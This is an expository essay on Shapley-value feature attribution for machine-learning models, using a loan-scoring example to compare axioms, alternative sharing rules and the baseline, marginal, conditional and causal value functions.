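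Next we add 2u₁. The attributions for savings and the missed payment stay at 1 and −1, and the total rises to 3, so the job gets the remaining 3. Finally we add u₂. The job and the missed payment stay at 3 and −1, and the total rises to 4, so savings get 2. We have found all three Shapley values without assuming that attributions add up across games.

Other games may need a more careful choice of steps. In *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, Pintér (2008) gives a general proof that uses marginality to link any game, through a chain of other games, to one in which all players are interchangeable.

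*Coalitional Manipulations* points out that strong monotonicity is attractive partly because it discourages people from underperforming on purpose. A model's features, such as a missed payment, can't choose to underperform, so the better argument for models is that strong monotonicity helps people compare them. If a bank retrains its model so that savings add more points in every coalition, an explanation that gives savings a lower number than before would mislead anyone comparing the two models.

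### Do SHAP's three properties suffice?

Lundberg and Lee built their case for SHAP on Young's theorem. They required three properties of an attribution:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and a constant φ₀ add up to the model's output. When φ₀ is the value of the empty coalition, this is efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that is already missing from the instance gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its attribution does not fall. This is strong monotonicity, worded for models.

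Missingness concerns features that are absent from the instance. It is easy to confuse with the null-player axiom, which concerns features that have no effect. All three loan features are present, so missingness does not restrict their attributions.

The list omits symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee wrote that they had shown to be redundant. The fixed order from before, with attributions of 2, 5 and −3, shows that it is not. The attributions add up to 4, and no feature is missing. Each attribution is also a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall if all of that feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The fixed order therefore has all three properties, but its attributions are not the Shapley values.

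Van Batenburg proved this in general. In his example, two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The Shapley value gives 1.5 to each, whereas the fixed order gives 2 to one and 1 to the other. He traced the mistake to a step in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof where they swap two features. The swap gives the result they want only if one assumes symmetry, which is what they were trying to prove.

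Van Batenburg's corrected theorem restores symmetry, but only for features that are present. Without this restriction, a present feature might be interchangeable with a missing one, which gets 0 by missingness. Symmetry would then give the present feature 0 as well, and the attributions could fail to add up as local accuracy requires. The theorem also assumes local accuracy, missingness, and a version of consistency restricted to the present features. Van Batenburg also corrected the weights in the printed formula, because in one of his examples the printed weights give attributions that add up to 1 instead of 2.

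*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and the 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still repeat the uncorrected claim. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses "missingness" to mean the null-player axiom, which is a stronger condition, but the fixed order satisfies that too.

The error doesn't change the numbers SHAP is meant to compute, since Shapley values are symmetric anyway, but it affects what Lundberg and Lee concluded about other methods. They wrote that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both, but a bank's fixed-order walk violates neither. The objection to the walk has to be that its order is arbitrary, and that objection is much weaker when analysts have a good reason for their order.

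### Why should anyone add two games?

Adding games can be natural in economics. If the same people run a farm and a shop, it is reasonable to expect each person's total share to be the sum of their shares in the two. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and null player. An applicant who wants to understand one score has only one game, so it is unclear why her explanation should depend on how a rule treats sums of games.

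The best reply concerns ensembles, models that combine the outputs of many smaller ones. For example, a random forest for predicting a number averages the predictions of its decision trees. With a fixed baseline, adding two models also adds their games. The forest's Shapley values are therefore the averages of its trees' Shapley values, so software can compute them one tree at a time.

Suppose the loan model is the sum of two parts, 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ and −3x₁x₂x₃. The Shapley values are 4, 3 and 0 for the first part and −1, −1 and −1 for the second, which add up to the whole model's values of 3, 2 and −1. Splitting the total equally among non-null features gives 3.5, 3.5 and 0 for the first part and −1 each for the second. These add up to 2.5, 2.5 and −1, but the same rule gives each feature 4/3 when applied to the whole model. A bank using the equal split therefore couldn't add its explanations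 of the two parts to get its explanation of the whole.

This is a good reason to want additivity for models that are sums or averages, but a weaker one for a forest that decides by majority vote or a neural network with no natural division into parts.

Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms still allow only one answer for a game v when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of v. A subgame keeps some of the players and ignores the rest.

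When the baseline is fixed, a subgame of the loan game is the same model's game for an applicant with some features already set to the baseline. If v₁₂ is the game for an applicant with a job and savings but no missed payment, and v₁ and v₂ are the games for applicants with only a job and only savings, respectively, then 4u₁₂ = v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂. The other unanimity terms come from subgames in the same way, and the uniqueness proof needs only the unanimity terms.

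The proof therefore never needs an unrelated model. This weakens the objection considerably but does not remove it, because the game v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂ combines the scores of three different applicants and is still not a prediction that anyone asked about.

Kumar and colleagues make another point about additivity by comparing two models. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would expect. The second model is the product of its features, which are independent and have an average of zero. If absent features take random values, the expected output is zero unless all the features are present, so the game is f(x)·u_N and every feature gets an equal share of f(x). With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The axioms require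 this equal split, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature.

Efficiency has its critics too. *Feature Importance* (2023), which compares Shapley values with another measure of how much variables matter in statistical models, questions why importance should add up at all when features interact. For a single score, one can reply that the applicant wants the 4 points accounted for. This explains why a division of the score should be complete, but not why dividing the score is the right way to explain it.

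### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Many classifiers compute a score and then convert it into a probability. Suppose the loan score s is the log-odds of repayment, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to the probability of default. The probability of repayment is then 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 50% for the baseline and about 98.2% for the applicant. Suppose a strict bank approves only scores of 5 or more, and codes approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The model then has three outputs (the score, the probability and the decision), and each has its own game.

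| Output | Job | Savings | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.319 | 0.169 | −0.006 | 0.482 |
| Decision, cut-off 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 0 |

The missed payment has the smallest attribution in the first two rows and the largest, in absolute value, in the third. It has little effect in the probability row because, near 100%, changing the log-odds by several points barely changes the probability. Its attribution is largest in the decision row because the applicant would have reached the cut-off without the missed payment.

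The interaction between the job and savings changes sign. Its Möbius coefficient is 4 in the log-odds game, where the two features reinforce each other, and about −0.11 in the probability game, where they overlap.

All three rows contain correct Shapley values, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one. Additivity applies to sums of games, but a probability is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, and no axiom connects the attributions before and after such a transformation. This also limits the ensemble argument, because boosted tree classifiers commonly add up their trees on the log-odds scale. The trees' attributions then add up to the attributions for the model's log-odds, but not to those for its final probability.

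Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied this for logit and probit models, which pass a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve. They assumed two independent, normally distributed features and averaged over the absent ones. The three outputs could differ in which feature was most important and in whether a feature's contribution was positive or negative.

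In one case both features are exactly average, so their Shapley values for the raw score are zero. But their Shapley values for the probability are positive whenever the average raw score is above zero, because learning that a feature is average removes uncertainty, and on the upper half of the curve less uncertainty means a higher expected probability. With an average score of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the probit formula gives values of about 0.135 and 0.048.

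The choice of output also matters for attribution methods that don't use Shapley values. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used gradients to rank the words and word fragments of a prompt by their influence on the next word or fragment. The rankings for the raw score, log-probability and probability of the same output had pairwise rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings.

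A common reply is to explain the log-odds. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends this where possible, because probabilities are generally not additive, whereas models such as logistic regression treat log-odds as sums. This suits an analyst who wants to see how the model combines its inputs. It is less helpful to a refused applicant, who is asking about the cut-off, or to a bank estimating its expected losses, which depend on probabilities.

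Even choosing log-odds doesn't determine a single game if absent features take random values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which a coalition's log-odds may be 0 or 4 with equal probability. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

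## Other rules for sharing a prediction among features

A bank's fixed-order walk and the Shapley value both satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom. Infinitely many rules between them also do, by averaging over all joining orders but giving some more weight than others. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two families of efficient rules that contain the Shapley value, one based on joining orders and the other on Möbius coefficients.

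### Joining orders and shares of coefficients

Each rule in the Weber set, named after the game theorist Robert Weber, assigns a probability to every order in which the features can join. A feature's attribution is its expected marginal contribution when the order is drawn with these probabilities. The Shapley value gives each of the n! orders probability 1/n!, while the bank's walk gives a single order probability 1. Every rule in the set is efficient, because the marginal contributions in any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders doesn't change that total.

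The Harsanyi set divides each Möbius coefficient among the members of its group. Let λᵢ(T) be the fraction of a(T) that goes to feature i. These weights cannot be negative, and for each group they must add up to 1 over its members. The attribution is

φᵢ(v) = Σ λᵢ(T) a(T), summed over all groups T that contain i.

These rules are efficient because they distribute every coefficient in full, and the coefficients of all non-empty groups add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley value is the rule with λᵢ(T) = 1/|T|.

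Every rule in the Weber set also belongs to the Harsanyi set. When features join in a given order, the last member of T to join receives all of a(T), so λᵢ(T) is the probability that i is the last member of T to join.

Not every way of sharing the coefficients comes from joining orders. Suppose that feature 1 gets the whole coefficient of {1,2} and of {1,3}, but none of the coefficient of {1,2,3}. If this split came from joining orders, feature 1 would always join after features 2 and 3, yet never last of the three, which is impossible.

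Such weights can also give a feature a negative number even though adding it never lowers the payoff. In a game worth 1 whenever any of the three features is present, the coefficients are 1 for each single feature, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three, and feature 1 gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A further axiom, monotonicity, excludes this by requiring that no feature get a negative number in a game where adding a feature never lowers the payoff. Gevaert and Saeys report Weber's result that only the rules in the Weber set satisfy monotonicity together with efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. If relabelling the features must also relabel the attributions and change nothing else, only the Shapley value remains.

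### Who bears the missed-payment penalty?

In the loan example, suppose that the job and savings always join before the missed payment, and that each is equally likely to join first. The job contributes 2 points if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, savings contribute 1 or 5, and the missed payment always contributes −3. Averaging these contributions gives attributions of 4, 3 and −3. The job and savings still share the 4-point coefficient of their pair equally, but the missed payment now receives the whole −3 coefficient of the three-feature group. It would receive none of that coefficient if it always joined first.

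| Rule | Job | Savings | Missed payment | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | −1 | none |
| Missed payment always last | 4 | 3 | −3 | symmetry |
| Missed payment always first | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | symmetry |
| Proportional Shapley value | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | additivity |

The missed payment appears in only one Möbius term, −3u₁₂₃, so a rule in the Harsanyi set can give it any number from −3 to 0. All of these rules apply to the same game and divide the same total of 4 points.

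The last row of the table comes from a rule whose weights depend on the game. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses the proportional Shapley value, which divides each coefficient in proportion to what the members achieve alone, ignoring signs. Alone, the job is worth 2, savings 1 and the missed payment 0. The job therefore gets two thirds of both the 4 points and the −3, and savings get one third of each. The missed payment gets nothing, because the rule ignores a feature that matters only in combination with others. This seems a poor explanation for an applicant who would have scored 7 without the missed payment.

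It also violates additivity. Adding one point to a(2), the Möbius coefficient for savings alone, and leaving the other coefficients unchanged would lower the job's attribution from 2.67 to 2.5. The rule gives the job nothing in the added game, u₂, so if it were additive, the job's attribution would stay the same.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* applies both rules to the uncertainty of predictions, using the width or an endpoint of a prediction interval as the payoff. On a data set of 79,788 Facebook posts with 37 features, switching from equal to proportional weights could change the ranking of the features. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest computing the shares under both rules and looking more closely when they disagree. This is sensible, but agreement shows only that the choice of rule makes little difference. The game may still describe the model poorly.

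### Is efficiency enough?

*Beyond Shapley Values* plays down the choice among the many efficient rules, in a passage headed "Efficiency is all you need". Any rule condenses 2ⁿ coalition values into n numbers. Shapley's axioms apply only to this last step, so they cannot justify the choice of game, and no sharing rule can make up for a badly chosen game. Il Idrissi and colleagues still consider efficiency important, because it ties the attributions to the quantity that the user asked about. They suggest that people like SHAP mainly because it splits up a prediction, and much less because of how it does so. They recommend choosing the quantity to explain first, then the value function, and only then the sharing rule.

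*Beyond Shapley Values* is right that the value function deserves more attention than it usually gets. But efficiency only fixes the sum of the features' credits, so a rule that credits all 4 points to the applicant's shoe size is efficient too. The Weber and Harsanyi sets exclude that rule only because they also satisfy the null-player axiom, so even the alternatives the paper recommends rely on a second axiom.

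There is also a good case for symmetry as a default. Shapley described his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players" (quoted in Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022, *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*). If nobody knows a reason to put one feature before another, giving all orders equal probability avoids assuming one. This uniform distribution has the greatest entropy of any distribution over the orders.

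A default also limits how freely the person explaining a score can choose among explanations. A bank that could choose any order of features after seeing the result could tell one applicant that a missed payment lowered her score by 3 points and tell another, with the same features and the same score, that it had no effect. Both explanations would be efficient. The bank therefore needs a reason for departing from symmetry that it can state in advance.

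### Asymmetric Shapley values

One such reason is causal knowledge. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, consider two features that carry the same information because one determines the other. Symmetry requires equal credit for both, but someone who knows which feature is the cause may want to give it all the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values are the rules in the Weber set, with order probabilities that reflect such knowledge. Frye and colleagues write that efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom single out these rules, but monotonicity is also needed, because the rule that gave feature 1 a value of −1 satisfies the other three.

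"Asymmetric Shapley values" proposes two ways to use a causal order. If causes join before their effects, a cause gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and its effects get credit only for what they add, which favours root causes. If effects join first, a cause gets credit only for what its known effects leave unexplained, which favours immediate causes. When the user knows only part of the causal order, all orders compatible with that part get equal probability.

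Frye and colleagues tested the first approach on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Their attributions divide the model's overall accuracy, not a single prediction. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and when it joins before them, it gets the credit for that shared information.

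This result depends both on the order and on how Frye and colleagues fill in absent features. They use values that are plausible given the present features, so knowing a person's sex changes the expected occupation. With a fixed baseline, a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero in every order, no matter how many other features it influences.

The second approach can serve as a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, a gap that arose only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, unrecorded referrals also favoured men, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both cases, so they could not be used to tell the cases apart. When department was added before gender, the value for gender vanished in the first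 case but not in the second. This test assumes that it is fair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department. If the college had steered women towards the competitive department, the test would not detect this.

Frye and colleagues explained a model that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity by letting the 178 time steps join in chronological order. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. The later steps added little once the model had the earlier ones, but they didn't necessarily contain less information. Each recording is an arbitrary segment of continuous activity, so the last steps would presumably have received most of the credit in reverse order.

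Asymmetric values do not satisfy symmetry, and they make the explanation depend on the user's causal claims. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong claims would cancel the benefits, and they want a domain expert to check them. The software still has to accept the user's claims as given. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a package for R and Python, describes how users supply a full or partial causal ordering and group together the features they want to treat equally. For a related method, causal Shapley values, they must also state whether hidden common causes affect the features in each group.

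### Proportional marginal effects

Correlation creates a different problem when the aim is to explain a model's behaviour over many inputs. Let v(S) be the share of the variance of the model's output that one can predict from the features in S. Herin and colleagues take the model X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and have variance 1. A third feature, X₃, also has variance 1 and correlation ρ with X₁, but the model does not use it.

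X₃ alone predicts ρ²/2 of the variance because it is correlated with X₁, but it adds nothing once X₁ is known. It joins before X₁ in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is ρ²/4. This is taken from the share of X₁, which gets 1/2 − ρ²/4, while X₂ gets 1/2. With a correlation of 0.9, X₃ gets about 20% of the variance and X₁ about 30%, even though the model does not use X₃. Some researchers call this "Shapley's joke". The null-player axiom does not prevent it, because X₃ still adds explained variance to any coalition without X₁.

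Proportional marginal effects avoid the problem by removing features instead of adding them and by giving the removal orders unequal probabilities. Let w(C) = v(N) − v(N∖C) be the variance lost by removing the features in C. If C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ are the sets of features removed after each step of an order π, its probability is

p(π) ∝ 1 / [w(C₁) · w(C₂) · … · w(Cₙ)].

Orders in which the losses stay small for as long as possible therefore get the most weight. Each feature's share is the weighted average of the variance lost at the step that removes it. The shares differ from Shapley values because the orders have unequal probabilities. If all orders were equally likely, removing features instead of adding them would still give the Shapley values, because reversing every order leaves a uniform distribution uniform.

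In the example, removing X₃ first does not lower the value, so the formula divides by zero. Herin and colleagues extend it by taking a limit in which only the orders that remove X₃ first still count. X₃ then gets 0, and removing X₁ and X₂ lowers the value by 1/2 each, in either order. The shares are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for every ρ between −1 and 1. More generally, they prove that if no feature is an exact function of the others, a feature gets zero when the model's output can be computed without it and a positive share otherwise.

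In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) require, at minimum, that a feature have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. In a simulation with two features and a correlation of 0.6, a Shapley-based method gave importance to the feature that had no effect on the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also argue that efficiency may be undesirable when features are correlated or interact.

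Proportional marginal effects satisfy efficiency and give unused features zero, but they must still assign the variance that correlated features can both predict to some feature. In the example, removing only X₁ loses (1 − ρ²)/2 of the variance, because X₃ can partly replace it. With a correlation of 0.9, this loss is less than 10%, yet X₁ is assigned 50%. That share is reasonable for someone asking what the model uses, but not for someone deciding whether to keep collecting X₁.

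The method also isn't additive, since its order probabilities depend on the game. And it requires that adding a feature never lowers the payoff. Explained variance meets this condition, but the loan game doesn't. Removing the missed payment raises the score, so w would be −3 and the formula would no longer give probabilities.

*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) compares the two methods on a model of the first COVID-19 wave in France, calibrated on real data. Shapley effects attribute 31.68% of the variance in the total number of reported cases to the probability that an infected person has mild or no symptoms, while proportional marginal effects attribute 88.35% to it. The date when social distancing took effect ranks second under Shapley effects, with 12.75%, and eighth under proportional marginal effects, with 0.46%. But for the peak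 number of patients in intensive care, both methods rank all nine inputs in the same order, and the largest share is 26.68% under one and 31.43% under the other.

The same paper examines radiation doses estimated from records of real CT scans. For the dose to the brain in head scans, the amount of X-ray exposure ranked first under both methods, with 27.6% and 27.0%. For the dose to the bone marrow in scans of the abdomen and pelvis, the amount of X-ray exposure ranked third under Shapley, with 13.8%, and last under proportional marginal effects, with 2.6%.

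These comparisons on real data do not show that proportional marginal effects are more accurate when features are highly correlated, although *Beyond Shapley Values* says that such studies have shown this. Nobody knows the true shares, so where the two methods disagree, the data cannot show which is more accurate. All eight inputs enter the dose calculation, so the scans also don't test whether an unused feature gets a share of zero.

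## What it means for a feature to be absent

Every sharing rule in the previous section assumes that each coalition already has a value. In the loan game, absent features have so far taken fixed baseline values. Three other choices are common, and each gives the same applicant different Shapley values.

### Four value functions

Let X be a randomly chosen member of the population. With E for an average over the population, the four value functions are

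- baseline: v(S) = f(x_S ; x′_{N∖S})
- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S ; X_{N∖S}) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- causal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The baseline game compares the instance with one reference case and needs only that case. The marginal game keeps the instance's values for the features in S and takes the rest from a random member of the population. It shows how overwriting part of the model's input changes the output, and needs a sample of real inputs. The conditional game averages only over people who share the instance's values for S. It gives the expected prediction for someone when we know only those features, and needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every coalition.

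The causal game uses the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. The expression do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to the values x_S from outside, which changes everything they influence but leaves their own causes as they were. The game's value for S is the average prediction after this change. Computing it requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which.

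*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When only education is present, the marginal game draws age and seniority from the whole workforce. The conditional game draws both from people with the same education, which treats education as if it could change someone's age. The causal game lets education affect seniority but not age.

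Many papers call the marginal game "interventional". The intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not the facts that those numbers represent, but the name makes the game easy to confuse with the causal game. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of 24 algorithms by Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), avoids the name for this reason.

To compare the four games on the loan model, suppose half of applicants have a job, and that 80% of applicants with a job have savings, compared with 20% of those without a job. A third of applicants have missed a payment, regardless of job or savings. For the causal game, suppose also that having a job causes people to save and that nothing else links the two.

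| Game | v(job) | v(savings) | Job | Savings | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Marginal | 4 | 3.5 | 1.53 | 1.03 | −1.27 | 1.3 |
| Conditional | 5.2 | 5 | 1.48 | 1.28 | −1.47 | 1.3 |
| Causal | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.03 | 0.63 | −1.37 | 1.3 |

The last three totals are 1.3 because the average applicant scores 2.7, not 0. When only the job is present, half of the applicants have savings in the marginal game, compared with 80% in the conditional and causal games. The causal game matches the conditional one here because the job causes saving. But when only savings are present, the chance of a job in the causal game stays at one half, since savings do not cause employment in this population.

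The marginal game takes the values of all the absent features from the same person, which preserves their correlations with one another, but some methods draw each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the model x₁x₂, in a population where both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. The average output is 1/2 with joint draws and 1/4 with separate ones, so the attributions for the instance (1,1) add up to 1/2 and 3/4 respectively. Separate draws produce even more unrealistic inputs, yet the analysts in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues rated the resulting explanations the clearest.

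### Why uniqueness does not select an explanation

Sundararajan and Najmi use this variety to argue against a common defence of Shapley explanations. Their argument has four premises:

1. The Shapley axioms allow exactly one attribution for each game v.
2. A model f is not a game, and there are several ways to build a game from it.
3. The Shapley values of these games generally differ.
4. The axioms apply equally to all of these games, so they give no reason to prefer one.

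The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't determine a single explanation of f. The loan table illustrates the third premise, since each of its four rows satisfies all the axioms for its own game. Efficiency doesn't distinguish between the rows, because the full coalition is worth 4 in every game.

The argument seems sound, but Sundararajan and Najmi overstate its conclusion when they say it makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". The theorem still determines how to share the payoff once someone has chosen a game.

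### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Whether a feature receives any credit can also depend on the game. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model f = y², which does not depend on its other input, x. The population has three kinds of member, and ε is a tiny probability.

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

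The instance is (5,5), and the average output is about 2.5. In the conditional game, knowing that x = 5 implies y = 5, so {x}, {y} and {x,y} are all worth 25. The first feature to join contributes 22.5 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets half of 22.5, or 11.25, although the model never uses x. In the marginal game, {x} is worth only 2.5, so x gets 0 and y gets 22.5.

The null-player axiom still holds for v, because x contributes 22.5 to the empty coalition. But the corresponding condition on f, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Dummy, fails. Dummy requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the model's output.

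The same failure occurred with real data from 442 diabetes patients. A linear model predicted disease progression from ten features, including age, sex, body mass index and blood pressure, but seven of the features had coefficients of zero. All seven still got non-zero attributions under conditional expectations, whereas a fixed baseline gave them zero.

Part of this may come from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional expectations. They averaged over patients with exactly the same values as the instance, and few patients match exactly on a continuous measurement. When they added a tiny amount of noise, no two patients matched on any feature, so the first feature to join always identified the patient and got the whole difference. All ten features then had identical attributions. Averaging over similar patients instead reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on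 how similar the patients have to be.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional attributions violate linearity. In the same population, we can add a second model, f₂ = x, to y². They explain y² as a function of y alone, which gives y the full 22.5, and f₂ as a function of x alone, which gives y nothing. For the sum, with both features as players, y gets (30 − 3.5)/2 = 13.25, but linearity would require 22.5.

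However, this compares games with different players. If x and y are players in every game, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from f₂, for a total of 13.25. Linearity must hold here because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result for a fixed set of players. The same mismatch could explain the failures of linearity that Sundararajan and Najmi found in an ensemble of two small decision trees, if they explained each tree using only its own features.

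Conditional attributions depend on the list of players, even when the model ignores some of them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added BMI as a fifth player, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell, although the model had not changed.

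### How a correlation enters the attributions

A feature that the model does use can also get credit that reflects the data more than the formula. Il Idrissi and colleagues take the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the features have a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given x₁ alone, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁. The conditional game is therefore

- v(∅) = ρ
- v(1) = x₁ + ρx₁ + ρx₁²
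- v(2) = x₂ + ρx₂ + ρx₂²
- v(12) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

and the Shapley value of the first feature is

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (ρ/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1).

The formula for φ₂ is the same with the two features swapped. At the instance (2,0) with ρ = 0.8, the attributions are 4 and −2.8. The second feature has its average value, and both terms of the model that contain it are zero, yet its attribution is large and negative because someone who knows only that x₁ = 2 expects x₂ to be 1.6 and the output to be 6.8. Learning that x₂ is actually 0 lowers the expected output to 2.

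Il Idrissi and colleagues propose replacing the conditional expectation with a different projection. The conditional expectation given x₁ is the function of x₁ closest to f in mean squared error. It is an orthogonal projection, like a shadow cast straight down, and it includes whatever x₁ can predict about x₂. An oblique projection is like a shadow cast at an angle. If the angle accounts for the dependence between the features, the projection can separate the part of f that belongs to x₁ from a correlated part that belongs to x₂.

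They report repaired values of x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and x₂ + x₁x₂/2, which are 2 and 0 at the instance (2,0). As they intended, these values follow the formula more closely. The repair also changes the sum of the attributions from f(x) − ρ, the sum of the conditional values, to f(x). In this example, a fixed baseline of (0,0) gives the same two attributions without any projection.

### Axioms for the model itself

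Since Shapley's axioms concern v, one could instead state axioms about f and see which value function survives. Sundararajan and Najmi do this for the baseline game, whose Shapley values they call Baseline Shapley. Besides efficiency, linearity and Dummy, they use three conditions:

- Symmetry: if f treats two features alike, and the features have equal values in the instance and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
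- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions.
- Demand monotonicity: if f never decreases when a feature increases, raising that feature in the instance never lowers its attribution.

Under some technical assumptions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this by rescaling the features so that the baseline is zero and the instance has no negative values, then writing f as the difference of two functions that never decrease. Each function defines a problem of sharing costs among users of a service, for which the economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin had already proved uniqueness. The printed result leaves out efficiency, but it is needed because a method that gives every feature zero would otherwise also qualify.

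This is a better argument for an explanation of f than Shapley's theorem, though it still depends on which axioms we choose. If we replace demand monotonicity with a proportionality condition, the only method left is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rates of change along a straight line from the baseline to the instance. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with the instance (5,1) and a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which are proportional to the inputs.

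The theorem also takes the baseline as given. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses a linear model with gender as an input to show how arbitrary the choice of baseline can be. With a baseline of zero, the attribution for being male is 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes them as 1. Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage. For example, a refused loan applicant can't change her age, so the bank can use a baseline with the same age, which gives age an attribution of zero and leaves only features she might be able to change.

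Marginal Shapley values are averages of Baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from the population. Averaging preserves linearity and Dummy, so Marginal Shapley values also give unused features zero, but it does not always preserve symmetry. For example, if f = x + y, and x and y independently equal 2 with probabilities p and q, and 1 otherwise, then the attributions at (2,2) are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, do not consider this a fault, since the feature further from its average moves the output further from its average.

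### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal game on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but anyone can enter a different number. Overwriting the entry for savings leaves the entry for the job unchanged, however closely jobs and savings are related in the world. The remaining entries therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output after the intervention equals the marginal average. The only causal assumption is that the algorithm's inputs cause its output.

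Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with marginal averages rather than conditional expectations, so estimating the conditional expectations more accurately would make the explanations worse. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use the marginal game by default, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes.

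The usual objection to marginal games is that they query the model on inputs that could never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested the consequences on 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. The marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

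The marginal game failed because it mixes features from points near 0 with features from points near 1, and such mixtures are themselves outliers. Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional distributions exactly because they designed the data, so this is a fair test of the two definitions. A user with real data would have to estimate those distributions and would probably make more mistakes.

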